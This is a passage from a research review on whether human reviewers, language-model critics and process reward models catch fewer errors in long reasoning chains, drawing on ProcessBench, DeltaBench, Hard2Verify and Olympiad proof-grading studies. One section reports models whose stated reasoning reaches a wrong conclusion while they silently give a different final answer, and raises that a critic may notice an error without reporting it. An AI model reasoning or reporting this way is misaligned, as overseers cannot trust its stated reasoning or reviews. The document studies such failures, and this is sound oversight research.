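This gives *p* of about 5%. The estimate is too low if judges tend to overlook the same errors. If both judges missed the same subtle error in 5% of proofs, they could still agree 90.4% of the time, but each would be wrong on about 10% of proofs, twice the estimate. Shared misses are plausible, since Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Their figures also concern verdicts on whole proofs, so they don't show whether judges could locate the faulty step.

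Low agreement does not prove low accuracy either. Two annotators who pick adjacent steps may both understand the mistake and differ only over where it starts. Agreement can therefore overstate or understate accuracy, and the size of either effect may change with solution length.

### How readers cope with long chains

*When the Chain Breaks* surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models online about how they look for errors in long reasoning. They answered after reading a sample chain that contained errors. Some began by checking whether the overall plan made sense, some went to the key assumptions and results, and one looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself.

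Many survey participants found the chains too long, repetitive and badly organised to keep track of. Four said they could not connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. Participants checked doubtful steps with web searches or against their own knowledge, and one wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors. People who read different parts of a chain could easily pick different faults, which may help explain why the labels for long agent records differed so much. The survey did not compare participants' choices, though, so this connection is a guess.

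The same team then interviewed 16 people after they tried a program that draws a chain as a diagram and marks suspected errors. One participant, a mathematics student, used it on a chain of 97 steps. She filtered out most of the steps, started from the final answer, and followed the marked links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Participants rated the program 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. One said that finding the root cause still took a fair amount of reasoning, and others found the diagram hard to read when many links crossed. The ratings show that people liked the help, but not whether they found more errors with it than they would have without it.

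### People tested against a known fault

A direct test of human reviewers needs solutions whose faults the experimenter already knows. Recchia and colleagues come closest to this. They gathered 650 short programs, half of them with a bug confirmed by test cases, and asked two programmers to judge each one. Both programmers gave the expected verdict on 95% of the programs. Anyone who called a program wrong had to supply an input on which it failed, which gave the programmers a firm way to check their verdicts.

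Clinicians did much worse on medical questions. Recchia and colleagues selected 319 exam questions so that an early version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, and gave clinicians the model's long answers without the answer key. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Individually, they matched the key on only 51–59% of the questions, and on 97 questions neither of the two clinicians who answered matched it. Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes, because the key reflects American practice and most of the clinicians had trained in Britain.

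Expectations also affected one clinician's results. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was usually wrong on this set. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model less often and matched the key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians' results did not change noticeably.

Neither test varied the length of the solution. No published experiment appears to have given people solutions of different lengths containing the same known fault and measured how often they found it, so we don't know how often people catch a fault in a solution of fifty or a hundred steps. Recchia and colleagues also built flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions that would suit such an experiment. They recorded the number of the first faulty step and had experts make many of the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. A researcher could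 add sound steps to some copies of these solutions and compare how often new readers find the fault in the short and long versions.

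## Do language-model critics miss more in longer reasoning?

Language-model critics score lower on longer reasoning, though the strongest lose far fewer points than the rest. Researchers have tested critics much more thoroughly than human reviewers because running a model over thousands of solutions is cheap. In most of these tests, however, the longer solutions also come from harder problems.

### How a critic reviews a solution

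The ProcessBench prompt asks a critic to review the numbered paragraphs in order and finish with a single number in a box. Before giving that number, the critic can write as much as it needs to. It can redo a calculation, return to an earlier paragraph, or test an identity on an easy case, as QwQ-32B-Preview did with the cosine solution. A basic PRM can't do this because it scores each step directly. Zheng and colleagues attribute the top critics' better results to this chance to think first.

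*RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice false premises in requests for recommendations. Detection rose with the length of a model's own reasoning and then levelled off, while the quality of its criticism peaked at medium lengths and fell at the longest.

A critic can also change its answer from one run to the next. Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times on every solution and took the most common answer. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview reached an F1 of 57.8 this way, compared with 34.6 in a single run where it always chose the most likely next token. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, improved much less, from 48.9 to 54.6.

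### Scores from easy problems to hard ones

Critics do worse on ProcessBench's harder collections. The table shows results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of faulty solutions for which the critic identified the right paragraph, and the second is the percentage of error-free solutions it accepted.

| Source of problems | GPT-4o, faulty / sound | GPT-4o, F1 | o1-mini, faulty / sound | o1-mini, F1 |
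|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.0 / 91.2 | 79.2 | 88.9 / 97.9 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 54.4 / 76.6 | 63.6 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8 / 58.4 | 51.4 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 45.2 / 65.6 | 53.5 | 74.8 / 91.7 | 82.4 |

Between the first row and the last, GPT-4o lost 26 points of F1 and o1-mini lost 11. On faulty solutions, however, the odds of success fell by almost the same factor for both models, about 2.8 for GPT-4o and 2.7 for o1-mini. GPT-4o went from 2.3 successes per failure on GSM8K to 0.8 on Omni-MATH, and o1-mini went from eight to three. The same drop in odds means a smaller loss of points for a model that starts near 90%, so o1-mini's decline could become steep on material hard enough to bring it down to GPT-4o's starting level.

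Longer solutions give a critic more chances to raise a false alarm, but this explains little of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on sound solutions. GPT-4o passed 91.2% of the sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. At the same false-alarm rate per step, it would have passed about 87% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps. It passed only 65.6%, so its false-alarm rate per step was higher on Omni-MATH. These comparisons do not show whether the extra length or the harder mathematics was responsible.

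In longer reasoning, small critics lose most of their advantage over guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two small models on finding the first wrong step in 200 faulty solutions from GSM8K and 200 from Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-7B found it in 52% of the GSM8K solutions and 33% of the Omni-MATH ones, and Mistral-Small-24B in 48.5% and 32%. Guessing from position alone could score up to 19% on GSM8K and 22.5% on Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-7B's lead over such guessing therefore shrank from 33 points to about ten, a larger drop than in its accuracy.

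### DeltaBench and much longer chains

DeltaBench's long chains are closer to what reasoning models now produce than ProcessBench's short solutions are. Three reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, wrote the chains. He and colleagues collected the questions from public sources, removed duplicates and sampled evenly across difficulty levels, which they estimated from how often six other models answered each question correctly. Of the 1,236 chains, 562 are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 on general reasoning.

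The DeltaBench team checked the final answers automatically, using rules, test programs and language models, and sent chains that failed the check to human annotators. The benchmark therefore tests how well a critic finds faults in chains that very probably contain some. It gives little information about how often the critic would pass a chain without faults.

Annotators marked whether each section was correct, was useful, changed strategy, or contained a reflection, where the model reconsiders its earlier work. For each faulty section, they also recorded the step where the error began, explained the error and wrote a correction. Each chain had three annotators and two reviewers, with further spot checks, at a cost of about $15. The annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant and about two-thirds of the reflections useless, so a critic has to read a lot of text that doesn't contribute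 to the solution.

He and colleagues score each chain separately and average the results.

| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but more than 60% of the sections it flagged were sound. It flagged the first error in 57% of chains and at least one error in 69%, compared with 37% and 51% for GPT-4o.

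o1-mini, by far the best critic on ProcessBench, had less than half of GPT-4-turbo's F1 here. He and colleagues looked at why the weaker critics failed and found that some had hardly reviewed the chains at all. o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often declared a chain correct without a thorough check, and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output tended to answer the question themselves. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models. These failures concern how a model handles the task, and they could occur on short chains too. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current critics can do.

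He and colleagues also plotted average F1 against chain length. Critics such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did well on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but all the critics did markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000. The team attributes this drop to the difficulty of evaluating long outputs. PRMs, which score the sections one after another, performed more consistently across lengths but scored lower overall.

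Part of such a drop can come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a critic always flags 60% of faulty sections and 10% of sound ones. In a chain of eight sections with one fault, it flags on average 0.6 faulty sections and 0.7 sound ones, which gives an F1 of about 52. In a chain of 24 sections with one fault, it flags 0.6 faulty sections and 2.3 sound ones, and F1 drops to about 31. If the longer chain had three faults, F1 would stay at 52. The critic flags faulty and sound sections at the same rates in all three cases, so a falling F1 does not by itself show that critics are worse at detecting faults in long chains. It could also mean that faults make up a smaller share of the sections in those chains. Harder questions also tend to produce longer chains from reasoning models, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

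### Critics from 2025 and 2026

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests newer critics on a harder benchmark. It uses problems from very recent Olympiads, mostly open-ended ones, and solutions from frontier models, whose mistakes are often subtle. The 200 solutions average 9.3 steps, of which 3.9 are faulty. Any step that follows from an earlier mistake also counts as faulty.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran several 2026 models on this benchmark. They report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps a critic flags and the share of sound steps it passes. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 69.4. With the benchmark's own, simpler prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 and GPT-5 had scored 85.8, so the newer model showed no visible gain on this task.

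Opus 4.6 flagged 62.5% of the faulty steps, and 82% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Its balanced F1 implies that it also flagged about 10% of the sound steps, five times the false-alarm rate in the earlier compounding example. The strict labels may account for some of its misses, because they also count later steps that depend on an error as faulty. A critic that names only the step where the error starts therefore loses recall.

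Wang and colleagues compared different critics on the same Hard2Verify solutions, not long solutions with short ones, so their results do not establish their claim that single critics are adequate on short outputs and break down on long reasoning. The solutions also have 9.3 steps, only slightly more than ProcessBench's. On Hard2Verify, most leading models of early 2026 still missed or misjudged many steps in advanced mathematics.

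### Long mathematical proofs

A proof has no final answer to check against, so a critic has to judge the reasoning itself. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had an open model, GPT-OSS, write 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5, set to reason at length, accepted seven of them. Neither giving it a correct solution to compare with nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed the problem.

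Seven out of 48 is about 15%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. The estimate is even less certain because the proofs address only two problems and come from one author. Even a 15% rate is a problem when correct proofs are rare. If one proof in twenty is right, and a critic accepts every right proof and 15% of the wrong ones, only about a quarter of the proofs it accepts are right.

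Leading models do better on some other collections of graded proofs, where accuracy can exceed 90%, but part of that accuracy may come from features unrelated to the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a crude rule on the Open Proof Corpus. It rejected any proof whose problem mentioned a triangle and accepted the rest only if they contained a row of three dashes, a formatting habit of the models that wrote more of the correct proofs. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The researchers also dropped every proof longer than 10,000 tokens from their datasets. All of these were wrong, so a critic could have scored well on them by rejecting long proofs. Without them, however, the results do not cover the lengths where a decline would be easiest to see.

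In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They picked a target grade from 0 to 7 at random and inserted mistakes that would lose the matching number of points under a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems. A gap in a fundamental step lost more points because later steps depended on it. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions.

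The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by its square, so a four-point difference between grades counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, and the best model without them reached 0.53. With both aids, Kimi-K2.5 graded 2.2 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 points too high, and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.6 points too low.

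Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading by having a model write a defence of each possible grade and then judge the defences repeatedly, judging the promising grades more often. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. Agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four at 0.64, hardly changed. The method needs a reference solution, so it would not work on a proof of something new.

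*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) also suggests that critics' weaknesses come partly from their instructions. It compared four open models with two frontier models and found that the smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate but up to 25% less consistent in their verdicts. With a set of specialised prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models could apparently do much of the mathematics, but not reliably with a general prompt.

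The GPT-5 experiment and the planted-error study show that critics accept bad proofs and misgrade flawed ones. Neither compared the same mistake in a long proof and a short one, so they don't show how much of this is due to length.

### What could make critics miss errors

One explanation is that the evidence for an error lies far from the error itself. A wrong sum is visible in one line, while a poor strategy may look reasonable until the critic compares it with what the whole problem requires. In DeltaBench, most critics were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors, which fits this explanation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. But a poor strategy would also be hard to spot in a short solution, so this gap does not show that distance is the reason.

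The surrounding argument can affect how a model treats an inference, even in a short text. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write and check proofs in a simple logical notation, which let a program verify every step. Most of the problems and proofs fill only a few pages. Models often wrote invalid inferences in their own proofs that they correctly rejected when shown them alone. This compares writing with checking, so it does not prove that a critic would accept the same invalid inferences in someone else's proof.

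A second possibility is overload, in which a long input crowds out the part that matters. The steadier PRM scores on DeltaBench are consistent with this, and so is one result from the Olympiad study. Adding the reference solution and marking scheme to the problem and proof helped on average across the models tested, but the smaller models GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed less well with the experts when they received this material. However, Ospanov and colleagues found that the smaller models often could not follow the reference solution and invented content instead, so the difficulty of the added text, rather than its length, may have caused their trouble.

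Critics may also be biased towards judging solutions correct. On ProcessBench, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed at least 90% of sound solutions in every collection, but its accuracy on faulty ones fell from 72.5% on GSM8K to 28.2% on Omni-MATH. It seems to have kept passing solutions as the problems got harder. Other models rejected more sound solutions on harder problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, for example, passed 95% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 55% of the sound OlympiadBench ones, so its false alarms increased as well as its misses.

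Whether a critic leans toward accepting or rejecting also depends on its instructions. Mahdavi and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B on the same proofs with different prompts. With a general prompt adapted from ProcessBench, it accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt written for proofs raised that figure to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs. In the Olympiad study, Qwen3.5-27B without its reasoning mode graded artificially flawed proofs 1.5 points too high when it had the reference solution and 3.4 points too low when it did not. A fixed preference for "correct" cannot explain results that change this much with the prompt, though a general prompt may well produce that preference in some models.

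Another reading would catch some of the faults that critics miss. Wang and colleagues combined three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b into a jury. Each copy reviews a solution separately, and the system then merges or debates their findings. A single copy scored below Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Hard2Verify. The jury beat those models by up to 12 points for 8–16% of the cost of running Opus, mostly by finding faults that single reviewers had missed. The five-vote test with GPT-5 shows that this approach has limits.

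A critic may detect an error without reporting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted simple arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of open models and let them continue. On grade-school problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. The same pattern appeared on newly written problems, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The team also extracted a direction from the models' internal activations that is associated with these silent recoveries, and strengthening it made the models better at identifying mistakes.

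However, silent recovery was rare when the models made their own mistakes. On the original grade-school problems, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 version reached a wrong conclusion and then a wrong answer in 15.6% of cases, and recovered from a wrong conclusion in only 1.9%. The planted sums were also much cruder than a flaw in an Olympiad proof, and the models were solving problems, not reviewing solutions. A critic could still notice an error without reporting it, but nothing here suggests that GPT-5 did so with the seven bad proofs that got past it.

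## Do process reward models hold up better as reasoning grows?

There is little good evidence that process reward models (PRMs) handle length better than critics do. A PRM scores a solution one step at a time, which could protect it from the overload that long chains may cause in critics. On DeltaBench, PRM scores stayed roughly level as chains grew, but they started very low. From grade-school to Olympiad-level problems on ProcessBench, every PRM lost a larger share of its score than GPT-4o or o1-mini did.

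### How a PRM learns to score steps

Developers make a PRM by training an ordinary language model on solutions with labelled steps, so that it predicts the label at the end of each step. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues built predicts "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and it scores every step in a single pass over the solution. The score for step 12 depends only on the problem and steps 1 to 12.

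People wrote the labels in PRM800K. Each labeller first had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Zheng and colleagues used these labels to train a PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model. They counted neutral steps as correct and left out any training problem that also appears in ProcessBench.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated the labels instead. A second model, the completer, writes eight endings from each step of a solution. The hard label marks the step as good if at least one ending reaches the right answer, and the soft label is the share of endings that do. If three of the eight endings are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The team trained its PRMs on hard labels.

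The researchers also labelled 160 steps from grade-school solutions by hand. Hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four endings, but less often with more endings, because each extra ending gives a faulty step another chance to reach the right answer by luck. If the completer recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, at least one of four endings will recover 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time.

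Long solutions can cause the opposite error, in which a sound step gets a bad label. Suppose the completer gets each remaining step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake. From a sound first step in a five-step solution, 81% of its endings succeed, so at least one of the eight almost always does and the step gets a good label. In a fifty-step solution, only 8% succeed, so all eight fail about half the time and the step gets a bad label.

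Yang and colleagues found signs that estimated labels get worse with length. They had two completers label the steps of 1,000 solutions. The completers agreed on 79% of steps overall, and less often on solutions with more steps.

Most PRMs have also been trained on few long solutions. According to *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), most solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd have fewer than 20 steps. Labeled late steps are even rarer in PRM800K because its labels stop at the first mistake. If one step in ten were faulty, only about 14% of solutions with at least 20 steps would have a label on step 20.

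### From step scores to a verdict

A PRM identifies the first step that scores below a threshold as the error, and an example from Math-Shepherd shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In the problem, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. One solution gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15*d*, where *d* is the difference between neighbouring terms, but the correct sum is 108 + 15*d*. The PRM scored this step 0.53 and a later step, which concluded that *d* = −2, 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM would miss the original error and flag the later step instead. A threshold of 0.6 would catch the error, but it would also reject any correct step that scored below 0.6.

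Choosing the best of several solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. The product is the probability that every step is correct if each score accurately gives the probability that its step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also uses the product. The main alternative is to take the lowest step score.

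Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a five-step solution gets 0.90 and a fifty-step one gets 0.36. A five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.5 gets 0.46, so it ranks above the fifty-step solution, which has no doubtful step. Using the lowest step score instead gives the two solutions 0.5 and 0.98, which reverses the ranking.

Some penalty for length is reasonable, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. It becomes a bias when the PRM routinely scores sound steps at 0.98 even though their real risk of error is much lower than 2%.

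The minimum score also depends on length, because the lowest of fifty noisy scores tends to be lower than the lowest of five. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with each added step, as it does when a PRM is used to find the first faulty step.

Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum by having their PRM choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. When they counted neutral steps as correct, the product picked a right answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%. When they counted neutral steps as wrong, the minimum was ahead, 77.8% to 77.4%. These gaps were only two or three problems, and the researchers called them minor. They chose the product and noted that it has a "slight bias" against solutions with more steps. The Math-Shepherd team uses the minimum and says it is following Lightman and colleagues, although they chose the product. Because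 the solutions in this test were mostly short, it is weak evidence about which method would work better on chains of fifty steps.

Yang and colleagues use only the last step's score. This avoids a direct penalty for length, and a solution that corrected a mistake can still score well. But it works only if the last score still reflects any earlier mistake left uncorrected.

### Scores on ProcessBench

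Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs. The table compares the one they trained on human labels with Skywork-PRM-7B, the best of the other five. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of faulty solutions in which the PRM correctly identified the faulty step, and the second is the percentage of sound solutions it passed.

| Source of problems | Skywork-PRM-7B, faulty / sound | Skywork-PRM-7B, F1 | Human-label PRM, faulty / sound | Human-label PRM, F1 |
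|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.8 / 82.9 | 70.8 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 43.8 / 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.9 / 31.9 | 22.9 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 14.0 / 41.9 | 21.0 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 44.3 |

Skywork-PRM-7B got worse on both sound and faulty solutions, and its F1 fell 70% between the first row and the last. The human-label PRM still passed most sound solutions but located far fewer errors, and its F1 fell 35%. The F1 of Math-Shepherd's PRM fell by half, from 47.9 to 23.8.

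An unsuitable threshold explains little of Skywork-PRM-7B's drop. Zheng and colleagues first used the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K. Choosing the best threshold for each collection separately raised F1 only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. On hard problems, no threshold on the PRM's scores separates faulty steps from sound ones well.

Zheng and colleagues blame the estimated labels, which they say work badly on hard problems for two reasons. First, the labels depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions, so they may not carry over to solutions by other models. Second, models often reach right answers through faulty steps, and more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained such steps. A continuation that reaches the right answer is therefore poor evidence that the step before it was sound.

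The human-label PRM's better results fit this explanation. Skywork-PRM-7B also comes from a Qwen2.5-Math model, so a different starting model is unlikely to account for the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports newer results on the same benchmark, where a PRM trained on estimated labels scored very low and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level training data, scored highest overall.

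The Math-Shepherd team, however, found the reverse when choosing among solutions to MATH problems, where its PRM beat one trained on PRM800K. The team attributes this to having four times as much data and to the PRM800K solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than from open models like those in its test. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. An estimated label describes whether a step is likely to lead to the right answer, which helps in choosing an answer but is less useful for finding the first false statement.

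The human-label PRM still declined, and GPT-4o, a critic, lost nearly as much of its F1 (32%) over the same range. Zheng and colleagues say that PRMs fall more sharply than critics. That is true of the best critics but not all of them, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also a critic, lost 48%.

### The flat curve on DeltaBench

DeltaBench tests the effect of length more directly because its chains run to thousands of tokens. He and colleagues attribute the steadier scores of PRMs there to judging the sections one after another. But when a PRM scores section 40, its input still includes the 39 sections before it and leaves out only the later ones.

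The table shows overall results for the six PRMs. The last column gives the percentage of chains in which the lowest-scoring section was faulty.

| PRM | F1 | F1 with a 5% threshold | Lowest-scored section is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.2 | 46.5 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.4 | 40.4 | 41% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 12.0 | 30.9 | 13% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data | 9.5 | 29.7 | 9% |
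| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 3.1 | 24.5 | 32% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 2.2 | 23.5 | 32% |

The best PRM had an F1 of 29 and the average was about 14, so scores had little room to fall as chains grew longer. A PRM that finds almost no faulty steps at any length will look stable.

The results also depend heavily on the threshold. For the main results, He and colleagues flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average over the whole benchmark. They did not reuse thresholds from benchmarks of short solutions because the data are so different. With their threshold, the two Skywork PRMs caught only 2–3% of the faulty sections. Yet the section they scored lowest was faulty in about 32% of chains, so their scores contained information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

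He and colleagues also tried flagging the sections that score in the lowest 5% across the benchmark. This raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 29 to 46, above the best critic's 41. They consider this an overestimate because the rule forces a PRM to flag a fixed share of sections. The reported recall of 74% is also surprisingly high for a rule that should flag less than one section in an average chain of 16. Still, changing the threshold moved the same PRM's F1 by 17 points, so it could also change how F1 varies with length.

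Ranking sections by score avoids the need for a threshold. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave its lowest score to a faulty section in 49% of chains. A random choice among 16 sections would pick a faulty one 6% of the time if one were faulty and 19% if three were, so the PRM's scores are clearly informative. But ranking cannot show whether a chain contains an error, since even a sound chain has a lowest-scoring section. The 49% also combines chains of all lengths. Comparing the hit rate with chance at each length would better test whether PRMs hold up as reasoning grows.

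### How to label a step after a corrected mistake

Reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it, so developers have to decide how to label the steps that follow. Yang and colleagues count steps as sound again once the chain has corrected its error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels the whole solution up to each step, so an error at step 10 still counts against the solution at step 50, even if the chain has corrected it.

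Suppose the only mistake in a fifty-step chain is at step 10, step 11 builds on it, and step 12 corrects it. The common labelling rules label this chain differently.

| Rule | Step 10 | Step 11 | Steps 12–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error (PRM800K) | Faulty | No label | No label |
| An error makes everything after it faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Sound if any ending reaches the answer (Math-Shepherd) | Often sound | Often sound | Usually sound |
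| A repair makes later steps sound (Yang and colleagues) | Faulty | Faulty | Sound |

The third rule can hide the mistake, because a completer that can correct itself may reach the right answer from step 10. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this with a judge model that reads the rest of the chain. The judge marks a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right.

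Yang and colleagues first tested whether repaired mistakes make existing PRMs less accurate. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no faulty steps and one in which the model had made and corrected mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 98% of the first set correctly and 88% of the second. Accuracy fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd's PRM. Part of this gap comes from the definition of an error. A PRM that rejects a solution with a repaired mistake fails this test but would be right under ProcessBench's rule, because the solution contains a faulty step.

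The team then had OpenAI's o1 label long solutions using the repair rule, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million examples. Human checkers accepted 96% of o1's labels, 73% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 67% of GPT-4o's. On a test set of 800 solutions, the new PRM accepted 81% of sound steps, and 15% of the steps it accepted were faulty. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 97% of sound steps, but 37% of the steps it accepted were faulty. The comparison favours the new PRM somewhat, since o1 also helped to label the test set. The new PRM would also be a poor tool for finding the first faulty step, because it rejects 19% of sound steps. At that rate, it would accept every step in only about 1% of sound twenty-step solutions.

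Yang and colleagues also report that the new PRM's advantage grows with length. Each PRM picked one of 64 solutions to each problem. The advantage is the new PRM's accuracy minus the average accuracy of five other PRMs.

| Problems | Average steps | Average tokens | New PRM's accuracy | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 2,339 | 95.0% | 0.4 |
| MATH | 13.1 | 5,376 | 81.6% | 6.0 |
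| OlympiadBench | 17.8 | 8,150 | 51.0% | 7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 12,908 | 26.7% | 8.0 |

The last row is weak evidence because the AIME, an American competition, had only 30 problems that year. Eight percentage points is between two and three problems, and Math-Shepherd's PRM also got eight of the 30 right. The accuracy column doesn't measure how well the PRM detects errors at each length, because accuracy also depends on how often the model writing the solutions produced at least one correct solution.

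A second AIME test gives stronger evidence for training on long chains. A small reasoning model wrote the solutions, and the PRM had to choose one from a set of ten for each problem, of which at most two were correct. The new PRM chose a correct solution for 16 of the 30 problems, compared with 11 for the best of three rivals.

The repair rule probably accounts for little of this. When Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on the same solutions but dropped every step after the first error, it solved six fewer of the 500 MATH problems and one fewer of the 30 AIME problems. Adding more solutions to replace the lost labels closed the gap on MATH. The new PRM's lead over other PRMs may come more from its training solutions, which have more and longer steps than those in the public datasets. Yang and colleagues call this difference a key factor.

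### PRMs that reason before scoring

Some newer PRMs write out an analysis before they judge a step, as critics do. *GPRM* (2026) describes one that also reads the rest of the solution. For each step, it checks whether the step is correct in itself, whether it still helps solve the problem, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. It then gives a verdict, which it also reads when judging the next step.

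Reading ahead could help a PRM catch a poor strategy, which may look reasonable until its consequences appear. It also has drawbacks that grow with length. The PRM must read a hundred-step solution a hundred times, once for each step, and an early false alarm could influence later verdicts. A developer using it to guide a model that is still solving a problem must first extend each candidate step into a complete solution. Each verdict also depends on the whole chain, so the design loses the feature that He and colleagues credit for the stability of PRMs.

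## Is length the cause, or the difficulty of the problems?

Length and difficulty probably both lower reviewers' accuracy, but no published experiment appears to separate their effects cleanly. On ProcessBench, reviewers judge individual steps less accurately when the problems are harder, and having more steps to check explains less than half of the drop in accuracy on solutions with no errors. Tests that vary length within one kind of task mostly find smaller declines, but these tests use formal logic, which isn't the kind of reasoning people usually want checked.

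### How length and difficulty get mixed

Solutions to harder problems tend to be longer, and so do faulty solutions, so sorting solutions by length also sorts them by difficulty and by whether they contain an error. The step counts that Zheng and colleagues report for ProcessBench show how strong this effect is. The figures below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Length of solution | Solutions | From OlympiadBench or Omni-MATH | Faulty |
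|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 steps | 614 | 29% | 56% |
| 5 to 9 steps | 2,044 | 60% | 65% |
| 10 steps or more | 742 | 80% | 75% |

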